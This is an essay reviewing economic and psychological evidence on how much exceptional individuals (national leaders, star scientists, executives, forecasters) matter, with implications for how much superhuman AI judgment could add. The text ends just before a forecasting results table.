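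Cédras's place at the bottom of the table also has little to do with economic skill. He led a military coup in 1991, and foreign governments responded with trade sanctions that crippled Haiti's economy. Inflation is also an ambiguous sign of a ruler's skill, because a ruler may print money through ignorance of the consequences or to pay for an army that keeps the ruler in office.

Incentives can also make a selfish ruler good for growth. Rizio and Skali review models in which autocrats promote growth because they own a large part of the economy, or because a powerful elite will remove them if they fail. In these models, how well a person governs depends on the constraints they face. Two leaders with equal judgment could have very different records, and the difference would count toward the 1.5 points.

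Nobody has measured how much of the 1.5 points is due to skill. If skill and aims were unrelated and each accounted for half of the variance among leaders, skill alone would be worth 1.5 / √2, or about 1.1 points a year. If skill accounted for a quarter, it would be worth 0.75 points a year, which would raise income by almost 8% over ten years.

Ottinger and Voigtländer's study of monarchs comes closest to isolating the effect of ability. Historians may call a king able because his kingdom did well, so comparing ability with results could be circular. To avoid this, the study used inbreeding to predict ability. European dynasties had intermarried for centuries, and crowns passed by birth to heirs of widely varying ability. Monarchs whose parents were more closely related tended to be less able, for reasons unconnected with how their states were doing. States did worse under monarchs whom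 inbreeding predicted to be less able, including in changes to their borders. Differences in the monarchs' aims are unlikely to explain this, since there is little reason to think that inbreeding made them greedier.

But inbreeding can harm health and fertility as well as judgment. Charles II of Spain, one of the most inbred European kings, was sickly and died childless in 1700, which set off a long war over his throne. The method also relies on differences that inbreeding caused, so it mainly compares impaired rulers with ordinary ones. A large gap between them is good evidence that incapable rulers harm their states, but exceptionally able rulers might not have helped theirs nearly as much.

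## What the deaths of leading scientists show

Exceptional people are easier to study in science than in government, because a small minority of scientists produces much of the published work. Leading scientists also have wide freedom to choose their research questions, and that choice is largely a matter of judgment. Economists have therefore applied the method Jones and Olken used for national leaders to science, examining what happens to other people's research after a leading scientist dies.

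### What coauthors lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Each had exceptional funding, citations or patents, belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, or had won a major award earlier in their career. The study identified those who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. It excluded 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death, leaving 112. On average, these 112 scientists died at 57, having published about 140 papers and received almost $11 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

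These stars had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, an average of 47 each. Most had not worked closely with their star. The average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years before the death. Azoulay and colleagues matched 96% of the coauthors with another scientist who had a similar career stage, publication trend and history of working with a star, but whose star was still alive. The output of these matches indicates how much the coauthors would have published if their star had lived. The study gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

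After a star's death, coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to matched researchers, or by 5.3% excluding papers written with the star. The fall became statistically clear after three or four years, and output never recovered. This timing would make sense if coauthors kept using the star's last ideas for a few years and then ran out; it does not look like grief. When Azoulay and colleagues assigned the matched researchers false dates for a star's death, the estimated effect was zero.

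A loss of about 5% for each of 47 coauthors equals the entire output of 2.5 average coauthors. Stars had published 140 papers on average and coauthors 88, so a star's own output equaled that of about 1.6 coauthors. By this rough count, the loss in colleagues' work was larger than the loss of the star's own papers, assuming nobody else filled the gap.

Some coauthors lost much more than others. The percentages below come from converting the coefficients in *Superstar Extinction* into total losses for each group.

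| Group of coauthors | Fall in output | Fall for other coauthors | Is the difference statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on the topics closest to the star's | 17% | 6% | Barely |
| Had a star in the top quarter for citations | 11% | 3% | Weakly |
| Had a star in the top quarter for NIH funding | 9% | 7% | No |
| Worked at the star's institution | 5% | 9% | No |
| Had trained under the star | 3% | 8% | No |

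The largest losses were among people who worked on the same topics as the star, and among coauthors of the stars with the most influential work. If stars mainly helped their coauthors get money, jobs and introductions, the largest losses should have been among former trainees, colleagues at the same institution and coauthors of the best-funded stars. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the deaths removed a source of ideas. But some of their tests of the alternative are weak. Only about five of the 112 stars had recently sat on an NIH panel that reviews grant applications, too few to show whether such a seat helps coauthors. The study also could not rule out that stars had influence with journal editors.

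Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined intellectual closeness in more detail. They looked for scientists who had died suddenly by searching for people whose yearly output dropped from more than 20 papers to fewer than three within two years, then checking obituaries. They identified 63 deaths and about 9,000 coauthors. They treated two researchers as intellectually close if the journals they published in cited much the same literature, excluding joint papers from the measure.

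Coauthors at a middling distance from the star published about as many papers as before the star died. Compared with them, the closest 40% published 11% fewer papers and the most distant 15% published 13.5% fewer. The number of papers ranked among the most cited 15% for their field and year fell only for the close coauthors, by 11%. Si and Wang suggest that close colleagues lose a source of ideas, while distant ones lose a skill they cannot easily find elsewhere. For example, a cell biologist whose statistician dies may know what to study next but be unable to analyze the data.

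The finding on close colleagues agrees with the earlier study and is the more reliable of the two. Si and Wang chose the boundaries between their groups after seeing the pattern in the data, although they report that other boundaries give the same results. A formal test of whether losses are smallest in the middle was inconclusive (P = 0.16).

### What the field gains

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied how a star's death affects scientists who work on the same topics but were not the star's coauthors. They used a larger set of 452 deaths, including some that followed long illnesses, and compared the dead stars' subfields with similar ones whose stars were still alive.

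To define a subfield, they took each paper that the star had published in the five years before death as last author, the position usually held by the head of the laboratory. For each one, an algorithm in PubMed, the main database of medical research, listed the articles most similar in content. The working-paper version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), gives the example of Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003. A 1998 paper from his laboratory on how yeast forms spores had 72 related articles, which together made up one subfield. Herskowitz had 12 subfields, and the 452 stars had 3,076 in total.

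After a star's death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% less in these subfields, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the gain outweighs the loss:

- Loss from collaborators: 11% × 20.7% = 2.3%
- Gain from everyone else: 89% × 8.6% = 7.7%
- Net change: a gain of about 5.4%

The direct estimate is a gain of 5.2%, which could be due to chance. It also leaves out the star's own papers, so if the star had written one in twenty of a subfield's papers, the gain would only have replaced those papers.

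The newcomers' papers were unusually influential. Azoulay and colleagues sorted papers by how often other researchers eventually cited them, relative to all medical papers from the same year:

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in number of papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
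| Top 1% | +38% |

Changes in the three lowest-quality rows were too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent ideas and on literature from outside it. The number of papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that did cite such work did not rise.

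In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH review panels and three edited journals, so stars do not seem to have kept newcomers out by controlling money or journals. Newcomers may have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own field. Their output rose by 13% after the deaths of stars with above-median citations, and by a statistically unclear 4% after the deaths of less-cited stars. There was weaker evidence that fewer newcomers arrived where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or held influential positions.

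### Hard to replace for whom

The two studies by Azoulay and colleagues are compatible because they measure different things. The 2008 study counts everything that particular people publish, while the 2019 study counts papers by anyone on particular topics. A star can be irreplaceable to the people who relied on that star's ideas even as the topic attracts new people with ideas of their own.

Competition from the newcomers in the later study could have caused some of the coauthors' decline in the earlier one. The coauthors who lost most worked on the star's own topics, which is where the newcomers arrived and began competing for grants and journal space. If so, the decline overstates how much the coauthors had depended on the star. The matched comparisons cannot separate the two explanations, because the loss of the star and the new competition both start with the same death.

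Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers on the star's topics replaced papers they would have written on other topics. Science as a whole also lost the star's work and some of the coauthors' work, so it benefited overall only if the newcomers' papers were much more valuable than the ones they would otherwise have written. The new papers' high citation rates suggest that they may have been, but nobody has measured the value of the work the newcomers gave up.

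Azoulay and colleagues conclude in the working paper that stars tend to stay dominant "a bit too long". The evidence for this is mixed. The influx was largest where the star's standing in the field had been slipping, as the argument predicts. But most of it followed the deaths of younger stars, and the effect for those who died old was small and uncertain. The researchers also say that stars probably benefit science overall, since the comparison covers only the end of their careers and misses whatever they did to create the field.

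A leading scientist's judgment about which questions to study also affects what other people choose. Collaborators build on the scientist's choice, and outsiders stay away. This multiplies the value of a good choice, but it can also keep a field on one path after better ones have appeared. If many laboratories deferred to one AI's choice of questions, this could happen in many fields at once, even if the AI chose better than any human scientist.

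### The scientists whom the Nazis dismissed

A death removes one scientist, but in 1933 the Nazi government removed many at once by dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scholars from German universities. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka 2012), a Japanese review of research on the dismissals, reports that 13% to 18% of university researchers lost their posts within about a year, including several Nobel laureates. Some departments lost more than half their staff, while others in the same university lost nobody. Later studies could therefore compare scientists who kept their posts but lost very different numbers of colleagues.

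*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Losing colleagues in the same department, even outstanding ones, had no detectable effect on the output of those who stayed. An earlier version of the paper reported that professors depended strongly on the quality of their coauthors, wherever they worked. It also found that the quality of a department mattered a great deal to its PhD students, who did not yet have contacts elsewhere. The results for professors agree with the American results, in which working at the star's institution made no clear difference but working on the star's topics did.

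The dismissals hurt departments as a whole much more than the individual scientists who stayed. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Waldinger found that dismissing stars did far more damage than dismissing other scientists, because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists.

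A made-up department shows how both findings can be true. Suppose one star writes 30 papers a year and nine colleagues write 10 each, for a total of 120. If the star leaves, the department's output falls by a quarter even if every colleague stays as productive as before. Now suppose the star would have attracted successors who each write 15 papers a year, but without the star the department can hire only people who write 8. Once all nine colleagues have retired, their replacements write a total of 72 papers a year instead of 135. The star's greatest contribution would then have been to recruitment, which takes fame as well as judgment about people.

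Recruitment mostly moves good scientists from one university to another. If the people who would have joined a German department went to Zurich or Princeton instead, Germany lost their work but science as a whole did not. The importance of people relative to equipment may also have changed, because research now depends much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, according to a London School of Economics article on Waldinger's findings.

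### Why the weaker member counts for more

Most scientists now work in teams, so the value of an exceptional scientist depends partly on their teammates. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones examined this in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), using 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents. They tracked people across different collaborations to score each person's citation impact, then tested how well the members' scores predicted the impact of a team's work.

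For a team of two with scores *x* and *y*, a general formula for the team's impact is

*A* × [(*x*^ρ + *y*^ρ) / 2]^(1/ρ)

where *A* is the advantage of working together and ρ determines which member counts for more. If ρ is 1, the part in brackets gives the ordinary average. As ρ falls, the result moves toward the weaker member's score. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that teams had a substantial advantage over people working alone, and that a team's impact was typically close to the harmonic mean of its members' scores, which corresponds to ρ = −1. For two people the harmonic mean is 2*xy* / (*x* + *y*).

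Suppose that a strong scientist has a score of 10 and a partner has a score of 2. Leaving out *A*, which is the same in every row, this is how improving either of them would change the result:

| Scores | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 20 and 2 (stronger member doubles) | 11 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 4 (weaker member doubles) | 7 | 5.7 |

Under the harmonic mean, doubling the stronger member's score raises the team's impact by 9%, while doubling the weaker member's raises it by 71%. The team's impact can never exceed 4, twice the weaker member's score, no matter how high the stronger member's score is. The weaker member is a bottleneck, an input that limits the result however good the other inputs are.

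The formula also gives strong scientists a reason to work with each other. Two scientists with scores of 10 and two with scores of 2 would have a combined impact of 6.7 if they formed two mixed pairs, but 12 if they paired up by ability. Ahmadpoor and Jones report that in every field they examined, real teams tend to consist of people with similar scores.

This pattern in citations may not be a general rule about how abilities combine. A leading scientist may give a minor project to a less experienced colleague and save the best ideas for work with equals. Mixed teams would then produce less-cited papers even if the weaker partner held nobody back. The data also don't include anyone with superhuman ability. But if the formula holds beyond the human range, an AI that chose brilliant experiments for a mediocre laboratory would add little, though it could add a great deal if it also improved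 the laboratory's weakest work.

### A few people write most of the papers

The usual argument that some individuals are irreplaceable starts from how unequal scientific output is. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of authors who write *n* papers is proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 people who write one paper, 25 write two and one writes ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, this rule implies that about 6% of authors write ten or more and account for 45% of all authorships.

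Large differences in output can come from much smaller differences in ability. The physicist William Shockley pointed out in 1957 that publishing a paper takes several skills, such as finding a good problem, recognizing a result and knowing when to stop. If the chances of success at each step multiply, someone who is 50% better at each of eight steps will publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸ = 25.6). Small advantages in judgment could therefore have very large effects, as Yudkowsky's view suggests. But the effects of luck and early success multiply too, since a scientist with one good paper can more easily get the grant, students and equipment for the next.

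A publication list also doesn't show how much of the work would have gone undone without the scientist. The 112 stars each published 140 papers with the help of dozens of coauthors. Some of those papers would have appeared anyway under other names, perhaps a little later.

### Discoveries made more than once

Simultaneous discovery is the main evidence that other people would have done the work. Charles Darwin had been developing the theory of natural selection for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him much the same idea in 1858. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) and argued that discoveries come once the necessary earlier knowledge exists.

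A list of double discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. In the 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate this by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, 368 apples are chosen by just one person, 184 by two people, 61 by three and 368 by nobody. The sociologist Robert Merton had counted 179 double discoveries and 51 triple ones, a similar ratio of doubles to triples.

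In this model, each apple a person picks has a 63% chance of being picked by somebody else too. If science works the same way, about two thirds of a scientist's discoveries would have happened anyway, and the rest would have come later. The true fraction of duplicates could be higher, because many researchers drop a project once a rival publishes. It could also be lower, because historians often count two discoveries as the same when they differ in important ways.

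The apple example also shows the difference between better judgment and more workers. With 2,000 blindfolded pickers instead of 1,000, the number of apples left on the tree would fall from 368 to 135, even though nobody chose any better. Adding copies of an AI could produce this kind of gain. But the original 1,000 pickers could pick every apple if each could tell which ones the others would miss. In research, much of the value of better judgment may likewise come from seeing what everyone else is neglecting.

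Merton thought simultaneous discovery was compatible with genius. He and Elinor Barber found 32 cases in which the physicist Lord Kelvin learned that someone else had independently made one of his discoveries. Duplicating those discoveries had taken 30 other scientists, several of them famous. On this view, someone else could make any one of a genius's discoveries, but it would take many scientists to make them all.

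Other scientists may also take longer to make the same discoveries. If a discovery is worth $100 million a year and would otherwise have come five years later, its discoverer has added $500 million, however long people use it. A researcher with superhuman judgment would also add value by making discoveries sooner, and the gain would depend on how much longer everyone else would have taken.

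## Whether more ability keeps paying at the top

Studies of executives, presidents and scientists mostly infer ability from results, so they cannot easily show how results change with ability. Psychologists and military examiners measure some abilities directly, often years before people achieve anything. These scores let researchers test whether more ability keeps improving results or whether the gains level off near the top of the human range.

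Cognitive tests contain problems in areas such as reasoning, vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial thinking. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call what the scores have in common general cognitive ability, or IQ. These tests measure only part of judgment, because the examiner already knows the answer to every question and no question tests knowledge of a business, insight into people or the willingness to abandon a failing plan.

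Even in ordinary jobs, test scores predict performance less well than psychologists used to think. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.31. Most of the underlying studies tested people who already had the job. If employers have turned away low scorers, the remaining scores vary less and the correlation shrinks, so earlier reviewers scaled it up to compensate. Sackett and colleagues argue that this correction was far too large, because many employers had not selected strongly on ability. By the new estimate, an employee one standard deviation higher in ability performs 0.31 standard deviations better on average, and ability accounts for about 10% of the variance in performance (0.31²), down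 from 26%.

Performance can keep rising with ability even when the correlation between them is low. Coward and Sackett (1990) tested 174 data sets on ability and job performance for curved relationships, and found them about as often as would be expected by chance. Within the usual range, an extra point of ability seems to help high scorers about as much as low scorers. But few people in these jobs have extremely high scores, and supervisors' ratings, the usual measure of performance, are crude.

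### The test scores of Swedish leaders

The best data on leaders come from Sweden, where the military tested almost all young men at about 18. It scored them from 1 to 9, with 5 for the middle 20% and 9 for the top 4%. Each step is about half a standard deviation. Psychologists also interviewed men who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score for traits such as persistence, emotional stability and taking responsibility.

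*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these scores to later careers. The table gives averages by occupation. The test scores cover only men born between 1951 and 1980, while the earnings cover everyone of working age in each occupation. The third column is calculated from a population average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9.

| Occupation in 2011 | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
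|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |

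In both politics and business, people with more responsibility have higher ability scores. But the heads of the largest companies score lower than doctors, who earn a third as much.

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used data on 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies. It defined large companies as those with more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets. The median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability.

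Their combination of traits was more unusual, placing the median large-company executive in the top 5% on a measure that gave noncognitive ability a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. Adams and colleagues based these weights on their estimates of how much each trait raised a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. More than 60,000 men still matched or beat the median large-company executive. About 18,000 of them worked in corporate management, and 3,610 of those already ran smaller companies, yet only 148 men in the whole sample ran large ones. Lack of interest in business cannot explain why so many able managers never ran a large company. Luck, experience, contacts or unmeasured skills must also matter a great deal.

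Adams and colleagues came closest to testing what ability is worth by studying executives who had changed companies. They estimated each executive's effect on return on assets, much as Bertrand and Schoar had done, and compared it with the executive's test scores. Executives who scored one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability had returns about 0.8 percentage points lower. They suspect this is because struggling companies look for more able executives. The result may also be due to chance, because they tested 18 correlations and one in 20 would pass the usual significance threshold even if there were no real relationship. Still, the data show no sign that the highest-scoring executives earned their companies more.

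### What moderate scores say about leadership

Barak and Edelman use the Swedish scores to support their view that leaders make decisions about a future too distant for extra skill to help much. They expect AI's main advantage over people to be processing large amounts of information quickly, a skill that IQ roughly measures in humans. If running companies or countries depended mainly on that skill, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. Instead, leaders' scores are, on average, at most about one standard deviation above the mean.

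The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks, because medical schools choose students largely by grades and exams. Doctors would have high scores even if the extra ability didn't help their patients.

A more general reply is that companies and voters choose leaders for several traits at once, which lowers the average score on each of them. Suppose companies choose one man in 10,000, close to the real figure of one in about 8,600 for large Swedish companies. They add up his scores on several independent traits, all equally important, and take the men with the highest totals. If each trait follows a bell curve, the totals of the chosen men average about 4 standard deviations above the mean. Their average score on each trait is 4 divided by the square root of the number of traits:

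- One trait: 4 standard deviations above average
- Four traits: 2 standard deviations
- Sixteen traits: 1 standard deviation

If companies chose leaders on sixteen traits, those leaders would score about as high in cognitive ability as the heads of large Swedish companies do, even though each extra point of ability would make a leader better by the same amount. No man scores 4 on all sixteen traits, so companies cannot choose one who does. Some of the "traits" could be luck or family connections, which help a man get the job but not do it.

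Moderate scores therefore cannot show that the gains from ability level off. They do suggest that cognitive ability is a small part of what gets people chosen to lead. In the sixteen-trait example, raising a typical leader's cognitive ability from 1 to 4 would raise his total from 4 standard deviations above average to 4.75, an improvement of less than a fifth. Raising all sixteen traits to 4 would bring his total to 16. If leadership works like this, an AI that beats people only at the reasoning the tests measure would be a somewhat better leader, while one that also beats them at persuasion, persistence and reading people could be far better.

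The example assumes that strength in one trait can make up for weakness in another. If a leader's weakest trait instead limits the result, as the weaker member seems to limit a scientific team, extra cognitive ability alone would add even less.

### A plateau among top earners

If better work earns more, pay is another place to look for a plateau. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Average ability also leveled off among the most prestigious jobs, though less clearly.

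Their explanation builds on a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes. When luck can have very large effects, or early success makes later success easier, many people with extreme results are fairly able and extremely lucky. Suppose a fifth of the top 1% got there through windfalls unrelated to ability, so their average score is the population mean. If the others average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, the whole group averages 1.0. That could be the same as the average for the men just below them, even if more ability raises everyone's expected pay. Ability would have stopped paying only if earnings levelled off among the most able people, which is different from ability levelling off among the highest earners.

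*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024; abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024) challenged the finding with data on more than 350,000 men in each of two neighboring countries, Finland and Norway. In both, average ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners. The top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than median earners, and almost none of them had very low scores. Earnings also rose most steeply with ability among the most able men.

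*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early draft of the Finnish analysis, gives more detail. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average cognitive score around the 60th percentile. The average was around the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings, and at the 80th for men in the top 1%. So the average score rose more over the last ten percentiles of earnings than over the ten before. Of the men in the top 1%, 29% had the highest possible score on the military's nine-point scale.

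Nobody has fully explained why Sweden looks different. Terviö called it a mystery and suggested that the countries might classify income differently, since some top earners can take part of their pay as profits or investment gains. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) found that cognitive ability predicts Swedes' capital income almost three times as well as their labor earnings, so data limited to wages could miss some of what the ablest people earn. Career stage may also explain part of the difference. Persistent Ruminator's blog post *IQ & Income* notes that the Swedish plateau is clearest ten years into men's careers, and that average ability still seems to rise with earnings after twenty years. The Finnish and Norwegian studies measured earnings between the ages of 35 and 45.

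Other Swedish data also count against a general plateau. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay kept rising with cognitive ability, even across four groups within the top 4% of scorers. An executive one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability earned about 13% more than one with the same noncognitive ability and height. Roughly half of this difference arose because higher-scoring executives ran larger companies. Even small-company executives in this sample earned an average of about 750,000 kronor a year, more than the roughly 600,000 at which the plateau begins.

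Differences between occupations could reconcile the two results. In Adams and colleagues' data, finance professionals earned an average of 1.07 million kronor with a cognitive score of 6.3, while doctors earned 834,000 with a score of 7.5. When a study pools all occupations, a higher income bracket can contain more finance professionals and fewer doctors, which lowers its average ability even if the ablest people in each occupation earn the most. Fortune (2023) reports that Keuschnigg and colleagues accept that very able people may prefer an interesting job to a better-paid one.

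The Swedish plateau is therefore weak evidence that ability stops raising pay at the top. The much larger Finnish and Norwegian samples show a steeper relation between ability and pay there, however the researchers analyze it. Even in those samples, top earners are far from the most able men in the country, so ability is only one of many influences on pay.

### Differences within the top 1%

Ordinary tests cannot distinguish among the most able people, who all get nearly every question right. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which gave gifted children of about 13 the SAT, an American college entrance exam that most people take at about 17. Children who scored in the top 1% of their age group on school tests differed widely on this harder exam, and researchers have followed them for decades.

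*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) tracked 1,975 people for about 20 years, all of them in the top 1% of ability. Those who scored higher at 13 were more likely to earn doctorates, patents and high incomes, and to get tenure at leading universities. This is evidence against a threshold above which extra ability makes no difference.

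*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) found that higher mathematics scores at 13 predicted more patents and scientific publications even among people with the same level of degree. The comparison was meant to examine whether abler students succeed simply because they get into better graduate schools. An earlier study by the same researchers found that people who were relatively stronger in mathematics tended toward patents and science, while those who were relatively stronger in verbal reasoning tended toward novels and the humanities.

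Finnish data on the whole range of ability show a similar pattern. Terviö cites research by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues in which about 7% of men with the top score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

These studies are the best evidence that gains continue to the top of the human range, but they mainly concern work that other people can check. A patent examiner can assess whether an invention is new, and scientists can repeat an experiment. Barak and Edelman would expect high ability to keep helping in this kind of work, since they think AI will be most useful there. Choosing which problem to work on takes judgment, but nobody has separated the contribution of judgment from that of technical skill. Higher scorers may also have been more interested in research or more willing to work long hours. No comparable study has followed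 people with scores this high into leadership and measured how well they led.

### Tiny differences multiplied by company size

Some economists infer the value of talent from what companies pay for it. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier showed that very small differences in talent could explain very large differences in pay. They assume that a more talented executive raises a company's value by the same percentage whatever the company's size. The gain is worth most to the largest company, as with Yudkowsky's $1 million innovation, so that company will outbid the others for the best executive. The second largest will get the second best, and so on.

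Each company then has to pay its executive enough to prevent the next company down from hiring that person away. The gap in pay between neighboring executives equals their difference in talent multiplied by the size of the smaller company, and an executive's pay depends on all the gaps below. With Gabaix and Landier's preferred parameters, the pay of the executive ranked *n* is proportional to

1 / *n*^(1/3)

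The top executive therefore earns 250^(1/3), or 6.3, times as much as the executive ranked 250th.

Gabaix and Landier used the pay and size of American companies to estimate how much more talented the top chief executive is than the others. In their calibration, the 250th largest company was worth about $25 billion and paid its chief executive about $8.3 million a year. Replacing that executive with the best one in the country would raise the company's value by only 0.016%, or $4 million. The same percentage would be worth $80 million to a company worth $500 billion, so large companies can rationally pay millions more for someone who is barely better.

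The model predicts that pay rises with the cube root of company size, so an executive at a company twice as large earns 26% more. This is close to the difference of about 21% that Adams and colleagues found in Sweden. But they also found that height and the cognitive and noncognitive abilities measured by military tests together explained only about a tenth of the pay gap between large-company executives and other men. Accounting for these traits did little to weaken the link between pay and company size. If companies are competing for talent, they are mostly competing for talent that the tests did not measure.

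The main objection is that pay may not reflect what people contribute. Some economists think that executives use their influence over boards to pay themselves more than they are worth, in which case some of the pay that the model attributes to talent comes from power. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* that American oil companies paid their chief executives more when the world oil price rose, though the executives had no control over it. Böhm found in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* that Swedish finance workers had not become more talented as their pay surged, either on average or at the top. The extra pay probably came from the industry's profits rather than from scarcer skills.

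Pay can also understate what executives contribute. For a $10 billion company, 0.016% is $1.6 million. If executives account for 4% of the variance in profits, one who is one standard deviation better than average would add $150 million a year, around a hundred times as much. The two figures compare different groups, and the 250 best executives in the country may differ much less from each other than executives in general do. But boards can also pay only for differences they can recognize. If luck hides most of an executive's skill, two candidates with very different abilities may receive almost the same offers. The 0.016% would then reflect only the differences boards can detect, and the true differences could be much larger.

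Gabaix and Landier's parameters also imply an upper limit on talent, and the best executive is already very close to it. Replacing that person with someone at the limit would add only about 0.0004% to a company's value. But this limit comes from extending a curve fitted to the pay of existing executives, so it describes the pool of people companies can hire. It would not apply to an AI from outside that pool.

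## How close human forecasting is to the limit of predictability

AI systems already compete with the best people at forecasting world events, a task that depends on judgment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They particularly meant teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools.

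Narayanan and Kapoor think geopolitical forecasting has a large irreducible error, and that trained people are already close to it. Irreducible error is the error that remains for any forecaster using the available information. Machines play chess far better than people, who are too slow to calculate enough moves, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to expose human limits as badly as chess does. Their argument is a more specific version of Barak and Edelman's argument that an unpredictable world leaves little room for better strategy.

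Forecasting tests this idea more directly than the records of executives or presidents can. A forecast of next year's election takes judgment, and anyone can check it after the election. A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions, so luck averages out much faster than it does for a chief executive who makes a few big decisions. The result doesn't depend on the forecaster's staff, budget or predecessor. People and AI systems can also answer the same questions on the same day.

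If AI clearly beat the best human forecasters with the same information, its judgment would be superhuman. If it stopped at their level but kept improving at other things, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be right about the limit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, called their prediction "a great test case" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

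### What a forecasting score contains

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions and checking which came true. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later identified a small group of skilled forecasters and called them superforecasters. The term now means people whose tested records place them among the most accurate forecasters of world events.

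The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Suppose the available information supports a probability of *q* and a forecaster says *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of irreducible error and the forecaster's own error. If the right probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% can expect 0.22. Researchers see only the total, so they can't tell from a score how much of the error a better forecaster could remove.

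Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their prediction is imprecise because they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If AI beat human forecasters by a small margin only because it was better calibrated, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that their prediction had held.

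### How AI compares with the best forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that converts Brier scores into an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Harford reported the index figures below in October 2026, and the Brier scores are calculated from them.

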